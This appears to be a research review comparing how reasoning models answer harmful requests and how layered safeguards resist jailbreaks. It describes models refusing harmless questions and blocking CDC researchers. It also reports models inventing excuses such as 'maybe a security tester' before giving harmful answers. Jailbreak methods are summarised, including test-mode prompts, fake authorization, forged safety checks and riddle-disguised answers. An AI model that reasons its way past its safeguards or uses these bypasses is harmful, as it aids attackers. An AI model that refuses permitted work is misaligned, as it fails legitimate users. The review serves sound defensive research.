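A trace can expose the purpose of a request or excuse it, and both views so far have evidence for the effect they emphasize. A natural explanation is that a trace carries out whatever training has made likely. Two models can then reason at equal length and differ widely in safety. The view can be written as a sum over every trace T that a model might write for a prompt x:

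P(harmful answer | x) = Σ P(T | x) × P(harmful answer | x, T)

Training sets both factors: which traces are likely, and what the model tends to do after each one.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for the discount code without telling a story. In half of its traces, the assistant assumes the customer was sent the code and lost it. It reveals the code 90% of the time after those traces and 30% of the time after the others, or 60% overall. If further training reduced that assumption to 10% of traces, the assistant would reveal the code 36% of the time. Training could instead leave the assumption just as common but cut the chance of revealing the code to 5% after any trace. The assistant reasons before answering in all three cases.

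A pair of real models comes close to this comparison. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and learned to reason by imitating the same 1,000 or so traces about science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to one model's training data. They gave both models 500 tokens for reasoning and sent them the StrongREJECT requests directly. The model without the safety examples gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the requests, and the model with them to 4.9%.

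### Excuses that no user offered

Yong and Bach call it "self-jailbreaking" when a model reasons its way around its safety training without the user trying to deceive it. They looked for it in nine open reasoning models, none of which had been trained to refuse less.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (three sizes) | 7, 14 and 32 billion | Imitation of about 1,000 traces on science and puzzles |
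| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (Qwen and Llama versions) | 7 and 8 billion | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 billion | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | Code problems, method not documented |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning on top of a distilled model |
| UniReason | 14 billion | Reinforcement learning on 47,000 mathematics examples |

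The reasoning models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the corresponding models without reasoning training. A single useful detail could make an answer count as harmful, but many answers went well beyond that. In a set of self-jailbreaking cases from s1.1-7B that the researchers checked by hand, about 90% of the answers gave an accurate outline with some specifics.

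When a user asked s1.1-7B for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, the model wrote in its trace that card theft is a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, and wrote the plan. In another trace that Yong and Bach published, a user asked how to make a pipe bomb deadlier. The model wrote that such bombs are illegal and dangerous, assumed the question was for a story, and answered it.

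Neither user had mentioned security work or fiction. The model supplied the frame that an attacker would otherwise have to write. Yong and Bach sorted the model's excuses into six kinds: a harmless motive, a hypothetical situation, a possible benefit of answering, a possible legal exception, education, and fiction. Most of these are also used as pretexts in ordinary jailbreak prompts.

The excuses also work as jailbreaks. Adding sentences from s1.1-7B's traces to the StrongREJECT prompts got past the refusals of the original Qwen chat model and a model from another family. The same sentence can therefore weaken a refusal whether the user or the model writes it. A story frame may work on some reasoning models because it supplies an excuse they were already fairly likely to generate.

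The source of the excuses is less clear. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for common phrases from the excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none. In a blog post about the research, *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) blames training on the average of humanity, "a pretty duplicitous species." That could explain how a model knows such excuses. But the Qwen chat model learned from the same human text and still refused, so something in the reasoning training must have made the excuses more likely or more effective.

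### What changed inside the model

Yong and Bach looked for that change in the activations of s1.1-7B. They gave the original chat model 100 safety-related questions from XSTest under two system prompts, one telling it to help with everything and the other to refuse everything. They computed a "compliance direction" from the results, much as Zhao and colleagues computed a refusal direction. They used a similar procedure, in which the model had to label prompts as safe or unsafe, to compute a direction for perceived harmfulness. A score measures how strongly the model's activations point in one of these directions.

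s1.1-7B already had a much higher compliance score than the chat model at the last token of a harmful prompt, before it had generated any of its reasoning trace. This is some of the best evidence for the view that training decides, because the trace can't explain a difference that came before it.

The trace then pushed it further. In 102 cases, the researchers compared the scores before and after an excuse appeared in the trace. They also returned to the same point and had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse.

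| Sentence in the trace | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse itself must have caused the difference. The experiment measured internal scores, but not how often the rewritten sentence led to a refusal. In a separate test, adding the harmfulness direction back to the activations just after an excuse made the model refuse more often, and larger additions produced more refusals.

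These models could still recognize harm. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the StrongREJECT requests, the models labeled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models acknowledged the harm in their reasoning traces. Yong and Bach conclude that self-jailbreaking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an old behavior.

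That conclusion goes a little too far. A model can lose its refusals and still recognize harm, and Yong and Bach treat compliance and perceived harmfulness as separate directions in their method. Earlier studies they cite found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless data weakened refusals even when no reasoning was involved. Excuses also appeared in only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the rest need another explanation. A useful control would be to train the same chat model on the same 1,000 problems with the answers but not the reasoning traces. If it still lost its refusals, the reasoning would have little to do with the loss. Yong and Bach didn't report such a test.

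The strict version of this view is hard to reconcile with a finding by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Yong and Bach, that reasoning models become substantially safer when forced not to think. The weights are the same with and without the trace, so training can't be the whole explanation. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that certain reasoning patterns can cause misalignment when introduced at inference, without retraining, as well as when introduced through training. A more defensible version is that training determines what effect a trace has, including whether it is dangerous.

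### Fifty safety examples

The 50 examples came from STAR-1, the open adaptation of deliberative alignment, and made up 5% of that set. Yong and Bach mixed them into the science and puzzle data and repeated the reasoning training, starting from the original chat model. The new model did as well on science and mathematics tests as before. The same method worked on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the rate of harmful answers to direct requests fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

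The retrained Qwen model still produced excuses, and about 37% of its safe answers followed a trace that contained one. In the discount code example, this would be like the assistant supposing that the customer lost the code but declining anyway. Training mainly changed what the model did after an excuse, which lowered its compliance score. So an excuse in a trace isn't reliable evidence that the answer will be harmful.

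Small safety datasets don't always work this well. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the full STAR-1 set barely improved the safety of a small distilled model and made it refuse too many harmless requests. Yong and Bach added the examples during reasoning training instead of afterward, which may have helped, but the two studies also used different models and tests. Yong and Bach didn't report whether their retrained models refuse too many harmless requests, so part of the fall in harmful answers could come from the models refusing more often in general.

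### Reasoning models and the chat models they came from

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of behavior in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each reasoning model with a chat model of the same size and sorted the reasoning models into three groups: fine-tuned on a small set of traces (the s1.1 models), distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and trained with reinforcement learning. The first two groups both learned by imitation, but from different traces.

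For harmful requests, the researchers tested only distilled models, whose safety score was 20%, compared with 80% for the chat models. Some of this gap may have existed before distillation, because DeepSeek built most of its small distilled models from base or mathematics versions of Qwen and Llama, not from the finished chat models. The s1.1 models are a better test of whether training removes safety, because they started from the chat models used for comparison.

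Kini and colleagues tested all three groups on toxic language. The models had to continue offensive sentences under different system prompts, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations from 0 to 100. Some system prompts were plain and six were adversarial, including one that gave the model a character exempt from content rules and another set in an imaginary universe. The table gives average toxicity for the three sizes that had both an s1.1 and a distilled version.

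| Size and system prompt | Chat model | s1.1 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, plain | 11.9 | 40.4 | 23.3 |
| 1.5B, adversarial | 27.5 | 43.3 | 36.4 |
| 7B, plain | 32.6 | 41.2 | 15.7 |
| 7B, adversarial | 57.4 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| 14B, plain | 27.4 | 44.3 | 22.4 |
| 14B, adversarial | 57.7 | 57.0 | 47.7 |

With a plain prompt, the larger s1.1 models were more toxic than the chat models, and the larger distilled models were less toxic. Both groups of reasoning models write traces, so the trace alone can't explain the opposite results. The results with adversarial prompts fit neither of the earlier views well. Reasoning models did worse than the chat model at the smallest size and the same or better at the others. A distilled Llama model did far worse than its chat counterpart, scoring 50.1 compared with 8.1. Kini and colleagues averaged the results across the six adversarial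 prompts, so they give no separate result for the character prompt or the imaginary universe prompt.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker than the grouping suggests. DeepScaleR, one of the models in that group, started as the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model. With a plain prompt, DeepScaleR's toxicity score was 23.6 and the distilled model's was 23.3, and their scores under the other prompts were also within a point of each other. Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to have barely changed toxicity here, and the increase over the chat model was already present after distillation. Nemotron, in Yong and Bach's study, has a similar history. Their UniReason result is better evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken refusals by itself.

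The choice of reward presumably matters too. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four deliberately flawed environments often learned to exploit the flaws for reward without being told to. Training on math problems with checkable answers gives a model less opportunity to do this, but it doesn't reward refusing either.

The reasoning models also did badly on harmless questions. Kini and colleagues asked the models to judge short everyday situations as "wrong" or "not wrong". On average, the chat models refused 0.5% of the time, the reinforcement learning group 15.8%, the distilled models 32.0% and the s1.1 models 82.7%. When the system prompt told the models to disregard human morality, accuracy was 70.4% for the chat models, 69.9% for the reinforcement learning group and 62.4% for the distilled models.

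The researchers' explanation for the refusals, excessive caution, is hard to believe for s1.1-7B. It was counted as refusing 72.3% of the harmless questions, yet in Yong and Bach's tests it gave harmful answers to about 80% of harmful requests. The smallest s1.1 model "refused" every question when it saw no solved examples and none when it saw five. A cautious model wouldn't change so completely. The model may instead have failed to give its verdict in the required form. Training on a narrow set of problems can damage instruction-following as well as refusals, and a count of refusals may not distinguish the two kinds of damage.

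Kini and colleagues suggest a common cause, which they call behavioral drift. They measured how far each reasoning model P had moved from its chat model Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence over whole responses. For a trace T and an answer A, it splits into two parts:

D(P(T, A | x) ‖ Q(T, A | x)) = D(P(T | x) ‖ Q(T | x)) + E[ D(P(A | x, T) ‖ Q(A | x, T)) ]

where E is the average over traces written by P. The formula mirrors the two factors in the shop example. A model can drift because it writes different traces, because it answers differently after the same trace, or both. On the moral questions, the divergence was 410 for the smallest s1.1 model, 27 for the distilled model and 19 for DeepScaleR, which is the same order as their groups' refusal rates.

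But the measure adds up differences over every token, so a model that writes more will tend to score higher even if each token differs only slightly. Drift also isn't bad in itself. Pathmanathan and Huang found that after safety training, harmful replies stayed closest to the original model. Whether moving away from a chat model makes a reasoning model less safe depends on what the new training taught it.

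### Traces that override a warning

In Yong and Bach's study, the models made their excuses in response to direct requests. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, studied reasoning traces from disguised ones. They took 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests that uses thousands of jailbreak tactics, and divided each trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analyzing it, and choosing a response. They called a harmful answer harm misidentification if the model had noticed no risk, and self-jailbreak if it had noticed the risk and answered anyway.

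Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers analyzed, and for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. These models usually detected something wrong but failed later in the trace. This is surprising for disguised requests, since a disguise is supposed to keep the model from detecting the harm.

Mao and colleagues found three ways in which a trace overrode the early warning. In 57% to 59% of cases in each of five models, the model assumed that a disclaimer would make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as harmless. The remaining 2% to 5% involved faulty logic, often after a prompt with complicated conditions.

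The reinterpreted requests are the closest match to what Yong and Bach describe, and they account for about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers. The two studies are therefore closer than the headline figures of 80% and 20% to 60% suggest. They also measure slightly different things, because a WildJailbreak prompt often includes a pretext. A model that treats such a request as educational may be following the user's framing rather than producing its own.

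Their remedy, Chain-of-Guardrails, corrects only the part of the trace that went wrong. It starts from 15,000 harmful requests and the model's own traces. There are two versions. Safety Recomposition keeps the passage in which the model noticed the risk and rewrites the analysis and the choice of response. Safety Backtrack keeps the whole trace, then adds a passage that checks the faulty step and a safe answer. The model then trains on the corrected traces.

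In Safety Backtrack, the faulty reasoning stays in the text, but the model doesn't learn to reproduce it. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, covers only the set S of tokens in the added check and the final answer:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t in S

When Mao and colleagues included the faulty reasoning in the loss, the rate at which a model with 8 billion parameters answered harmfully rose from 8.0% to 22.4% on WildJailbreak prompts. It rose from 26.8% to 59.8% on prompts from PAIR, an attack in which another model rewords a request in ordinary language. Both versions were trained on the same texts and differed only in which tokens counted toward the loss. This strongly supports the view that training decides.

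### Disguised requests after safety training

A few safety examples might teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests but not the same requests presented in a story. Yong and Bach added examples that contained only undisguised requests, then tested the effect of attacks. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama 8B, reasoning | With 50 safety examples |
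|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct StrongREJECT requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Template adapted to the target model | 85.4% | 14.3% | 87.2% | 16.7% |
| Request moved into the past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The objection is partly right. Models trained on the 50 safety examples resisted disguised requests far better than models with no safety training, so the protection wasn't limited to plainly worded requests. But the three attacks on StrongREJECT requests added 5 to 12 percentage points to the success rate on s1.1-7B, and 9 to 12 points on the retrained version. The safety examples greatly lowered the baseline success rate but didn't reduce the increase from the attacks. The comparison is imperfect because s1.1-7B had less room for an increase.

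Training on the full STAR-1 set, which has about 20 times as many examples of the same kind, reduced the WildJailbreak rate on the Llama model only from 24.6% to 21.4%. RECAP, the reinforcement learning method that Zhou and colleagues compared with SARA, reduced it to 11.3%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training needs to include adversarial prompts, which agrees with WildTeaming's finding that training on both plain and disguised requests works best.

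Mao and colleagues found a wider gap between direct and disguised requests. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which had some resistance to direct requests before the extra training. The last column is the average score on four tests of science, mathematics and code.

| Extra training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | PAIR | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 38.8% | 81.7% | 81.3 |
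| SafeChain | 17.0% | 36.8% | 70.7% | 76.0 |
| STAR-1 | 0.7% | 20.0% | 37.8% | 79.6 |
| SafeKey | 0.3% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 73.5 |
| Safety Backtrack | 1.5% | 8.0% | 26.8% | 80.8 |
| Safety Recomposition | 1.9% | 9.2% | 28.1% | 79.9 |

After STAR-1 training, the model answered almost no direct requests harmfully, but more than a third of the PAIR prompts still succeeded. A developer who tested only direct requests would have missed this weakness. SafeChain also trains on traces about safety but barely helped, so including safety reasoning in the data isn't enough. SafeKey resisted PAIR best but lost almost eight points on the reasoning tests. Mao and colleagues' own methods preserved more reasoning ability, but they drew on a much larger pool of harmful requests than STAR-1's 1,000 or so examples, which may explain part of their advantage over it.

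None of these tests isolates the effect of a story, a persona or a promised reward. Moving a request into the past tense is a minimal reframing that changes only the apparent time. WildJailbreak mixes many tactics and doesn't score them separately. Kini and colleagues did use a persona, but to produce offensive language rather than dangerous instructions. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on equally small safety sets, one with plain requests and the other with the same requests inside stories. It would then test both copies on personas and promised rewards that neither had seen.

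## The view that a model's own refusals are not enough

Safety training has made disguised requests succeed less often, but some still work. After the training that Mao and colleagues found most effective against WildJailbreak prompts, their Qwen model still answered 8% of them harmfully. An attacker who can write a new prompt after each refusal needs only one prompt to work. On this view, a developer should treat refusals as one protection among several, and some of the others should depend as little as possible on what the attacker writes.

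### Why refusals are easy to influence

A chatbot judges a user's purpose from the conversation, much of which the user writes. It usually has no way to check whether someone who claims to be a novelist is one. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, says misuse is possible because generative AI can't easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

The online shop can protect its discount code with a small program that checks every reply and blocks any that contains the current code. The program never reads the customer's message, so it makes no difference whether the customer asked for a whispered scene, a talkative clerk or help in exchange for a five-star review.

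Repetition strengthens the case. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse every version of a request and an attacker learns from each reply. In tests by Conley and Chang, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.19% of the time against single messages and 11.16% of the time against attacks spread over several messages. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models failed less often against the longer attacks, so extra messages don't always help the attacker.

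The most striking example of refusals failing comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It refused every direct request about mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried three attacks:

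| What the attack changed | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting: a simulated test mode without restrictions | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Speaker: an invented user with special authorization | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Reply: a forged safety check already in place | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The first two are reframing attacks. The test-mode prompt needed only a user's message. It had circulated on social media as a jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one.

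### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A classifier here is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. The system blocks any text that scores above a threshold, and lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless conversations. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the model's answer.

A story changes the apparent reason for writing harmful instructions, but often leaves the instructions intact. If a character in a thriller correctly explains how to make a nerve agent, a reader can follow the explanation and ignore the plot. An output classifier that never sees the prompt can score the explanation alone. Developers also don't train the classifier to please users or stay in character, so it has no competing objective that an attacker could exploit through framing. The classifier can still miss the explanation through mismatched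 generalization if its training examples included few explanations in that style.

How much a classifier adds depends on how much its failures overlap with the model's. Suppose 20% of attacks get past a model's refusals and 5% would get past the classifier. If the failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the model's refusals, 5% get past both.

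Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Anthropic writes rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, generates artificial examples from those rules, and trains classifiers on the examples. The first version had separate input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. Some attackers scattered a request across harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble. Others got the model to answer in harmless-sounding substitute terms.

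One published illustration turns instructions for making hydrochloric acid into a riddle with poetic names for the ingredients. An output classifier that hasn't seen the prompt can't easily tell what the names stand for. So a frame can defeat this kind of classifier if it changes the words of the answer as well as the setting. The disguise may also make the answer worse. Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

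Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and scores the reply in that context as the model writes it. This classifier is somewhat less independent because it also reads the attacker's story. But it still performs only one task, and the context lets it decode the riddle.

### Making the checks cheap enough

Running a second language model on every conversation is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore added a probe, a very small classifier that uses the activations the chatbot has already computed. At token t, the probe's score is

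zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the set of activations, and W and b are numbers learned in training. A higher score means a higher estimated probability of harm. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a refusal.

The researchers also had to handle conversations that start harmlessly and turn harmful later. In the shop's scene, the first lines of dialogue are innocent and the code appears only at the end, but a training label covers the whole exchange. Ordinary training would therefore train the probe to flag the innocent lines too. The researchers gave each position a weight that grows exponentially with its averaged score, so training concentrated on the passages that the probe scored highest for harm.

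In the finished system, the probe reads everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than the errors of two separate classifiers did. This kind of independence makes an extra layer worthwhile.

The researchers had people attack four versions of the system. They counted it as a serious failure when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

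| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious failures | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

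The last version uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. At the first version's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four serious failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounties partway through.

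Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They contrast this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it. Some of its refusals presumably stopped real attacks, so the rate of false alarms should be lower than 0.05%.

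In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty program had found such methods for the previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design from Google, in which a probe is backed by a classifier that takes more compute to run. Two thresholds determine how many cases need the second check. The researchers tried to reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, including false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless examples that are difficult to tell from harmful ones.

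### Watching conversations and accounts

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a request for a weapon if the user spreads it over ten exchanges whose messages each look innocent. Monitoring the whole conversation can catch this, and monitoring the account can also connect separate conversations. For example, the shop might notice that one customer has asked for the discount code as a scene, as a clerk's confession and as a reward for a review, even though the assistant declined each time.

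Account monitoring mainly makes repetition costly. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the company closes the account after a failed attempt with probability q. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds with that account is

p / [p + (1 − p)q]

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and nobody is monitoring, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If each failed attempt also has a 10% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 17%. With five such accounts, it rises to about 60%, so the benefit of closing accounts depends heavily on how hard it is to open new ones. The company may also close an account too late, after the user has already copied the answer.

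OpenAI uses monitor models and enforcement alongside its chatbots' refusals. To test its biological safeguards, it gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, access to prototype safeguards and to models with some guardrails removed. The testers could read the monitors' reasoning and have individual protections switched off. With this kind of access, testers can find out which layer stopped an attack, which outsiders can rarely do.

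When a model acts as an agent, a check on its final message may miss harmful actions it took earlier. An assistant with an email account could send the customer the code and then write a harmless reply in the chat. Mia and colleagues found that planning, memory and tool use can remain unsafe even when a filter cleans up the final response. They also found that the benefit of a defense varied a great deal with the model and the attack.

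### Removing dangerous material from training

The protections described so far are all meant to stop a model from revealing something it knows. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. A frame can make a model more willing to answer, but this is of little use to an attacker if the model lacks the knowledge.

An evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates how limited ability can reduce harm when refusals don't, although it didn't test removal. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

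Removal works best for narrow knowledge that a model can't easily reconstruct. It works less well for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at programming may be able to work out much of what the missing texts would have taught it. Removal works badly for the shop, whose assistant needs the discount code to do its job. It also can't stop a user from pasting the missing information into the prompt, and it denies the same knowledge to people who defend networks.

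### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO tested whether commercial chatbots would help plan an attack. Its investigators chose the four most-used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026), they posed as ordinary users, so they were testing the products and not just the models.

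Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them each time with what GAO calls common bypass techniques. Each platform produced usable attack information, including specific targets, in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, one of them the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

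GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new. But the platforms assembled it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies told GAO they continually test and expand their safeguards, use several layers of protection, and have improved their models and safeguards since the tests. GAO's Kevin Walsh accepted that the companies were working on the problem but concluded that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous".

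These tests show that safeguards can fail in ordinary use, but they provide little evidence of why. GAO hasn't published the techniques, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators used stories, personas, something else or a mixture. The investigators ran the test once on each platform, and GAO doesn't disclose which platform produced which plan. The companies already had several layers of safeguards in place, and the investigators got through all of them. The result therefore weakens the case for trusting the other layers, as they stood that spring, as much as it weakens the case for depending on refusals.

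### FAR.AI's comparison of four systems

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, gives a more encouraging picture of the best systems. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, including story and role-play framings, false authority and encodings. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They ran these against four companies' flagship models through the companies' own interfaces, where the companies could apply protections beyond the models' refusals.

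The 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half stated a harmful aim openly. The other half asked for technical details that experts judged harmful whatever reason a user might give, so a safeguard that checks the content of the answer should do well on that half.

Testing every combination on every request would have been impractical, so a combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in an area, and then on half of 24 others. To count as a "universal" jailbreak, it had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests in that area.

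| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a lower limit. If 0.3% of random combinations worked, a test of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time, so the experiment can't rule out a rate that low. The dollar amounts also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating actual prices.

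All four systems reason before they answer, so a reasoning trace alone doesn't protect a system from these attacks. Timm and colleagues say the two systems that resisted the attacks did so because of more than a year of work on layered defenses, pointing to Anthropic's classifiers and similar protections at OpenAI. This is plausible, but they tested each system as a whole, so better refusals could account for some or even most of the difference. Google's researchers had published their probe design six months earlier, so knowing how to build such a filter isn't enough. The filter also has to cover the right topics and use a threshold strict enough to stop attacks.

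Claude and ChatGPT resisted FAR.AI's tests in July, but GAO had obtained attack plans from both in the spring. The companies may have improved their safeguards in between, but the tests also measured different things. FAR.AI used fixed prompts, some with scripted follow-ups, and counted only methods that worked on most requests in an area. GAO's investigators needed only one plan from each platform and had hours to get it. A system can refuse every prompt in FAR.AI's collection and still comply with a person who keeps adapting their requests.

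Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest systems. Their automated judges also missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the true counts may be higher.

### The case against relying on outside layers

Classifiers are also trained models, so an attacker can search for their weaknesses just as for a chatbot's. The riddles that got past Anthropic's earlier output classifier closely resemble a story frame. A defender of refusals can also point out that classifiers are inflexible. If a customer asks for the scene with the whispered code, a well-trained assistant can invent a code and finish the scene, but the shop's filter can only block the whole reply.

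Bluntness matters more when the user has urgent work. Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. A system that refuses only one query in 2,000 may still refuse a virologist every day, because the refusals won't fall evenly on all users. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

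Anthropic's experiments with these classifiers also covered only a few kinds of weapon. A story that gets a model to write harassment or a fake news article would pass through a filter trained on chemistry and biology. Companies can build more classifiers, but each one adds false alarms. The surrounding story also matters more for harassment than for weapons, since the same insult may be abuse in a message to a colleague and ordinary dialogue in a novel. An answer is much easier to judge apart from its story when the danger lies in technical instructions.

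Cunningham and colleagues, who developed these classifiers, write that no defense is perfectly robust and that attackers typically find new ways around defenses that used to work. One of their suggestions is to train the chatbot to resist requests for disguised answers, which would make the model's own behavior part of the defense.

A company can pause a release or add a filter only while it controls access to the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer without classifiers or account monitoring, and the company can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI in West Point's *CTC Sentinel*, calls this the "abliteration" problem, after a method that strips guardrails from open-weight models.

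When a model's weights can be downloaded, removing material from training has an advantage over every other protection here. A person who downloads the weights can leave out any filter, but to undo the removal they would have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

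## Does reasoning raise or lower the success rate, and does the kind of reasoning matter?

The most direct test is to run the same attack on a model with reasoning on and with reasoning off, and compare the success rates. If the effect of reasoning depends on how a model was trained, it should differ from one model to the next. Several groups have run this experiment, but rarely with a story, persona or reward frame on its own.

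### Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 series, let the user turn the reasoning trace on or off. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) used this switch to test four attacks. Only AutoDAN clearly involves reframing. It uses a genetic algorithm to generate readable prompts, and the published example asks the model to write what a scheming character says. The other three attacks add a suffix found by automated search, a sample question with a compliant answer, or fake text that resembles the model's own reply. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

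| Model | AutoDAN | Machine-found suffix | Sample answer | Forged reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.9% / 97.1% | 73.3% / 90.2% | 95.0% / 97.3% | 78.7% / 82.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.9% / 98.1% | 5.6% / 33.3% | 75.6% / 55.2% | 10.8% / 13.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2% / 70.8% | 1.0% / 6.2% | 0.6% / 3.1% | 0.0% / 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9% / 40.2% | 0.8% / 9.2% | 0.2% / 3.3% | 0.4% / 2.1% |

Reasoning raised the success rate in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the sample-answer attack on Qwen3-1.7B, where the rate fell from 75.6% to 55.2%. Reasoning may have interrupted the model's tendency to copy the sample, but it slightly raised the same attack's success rate at every other model size.

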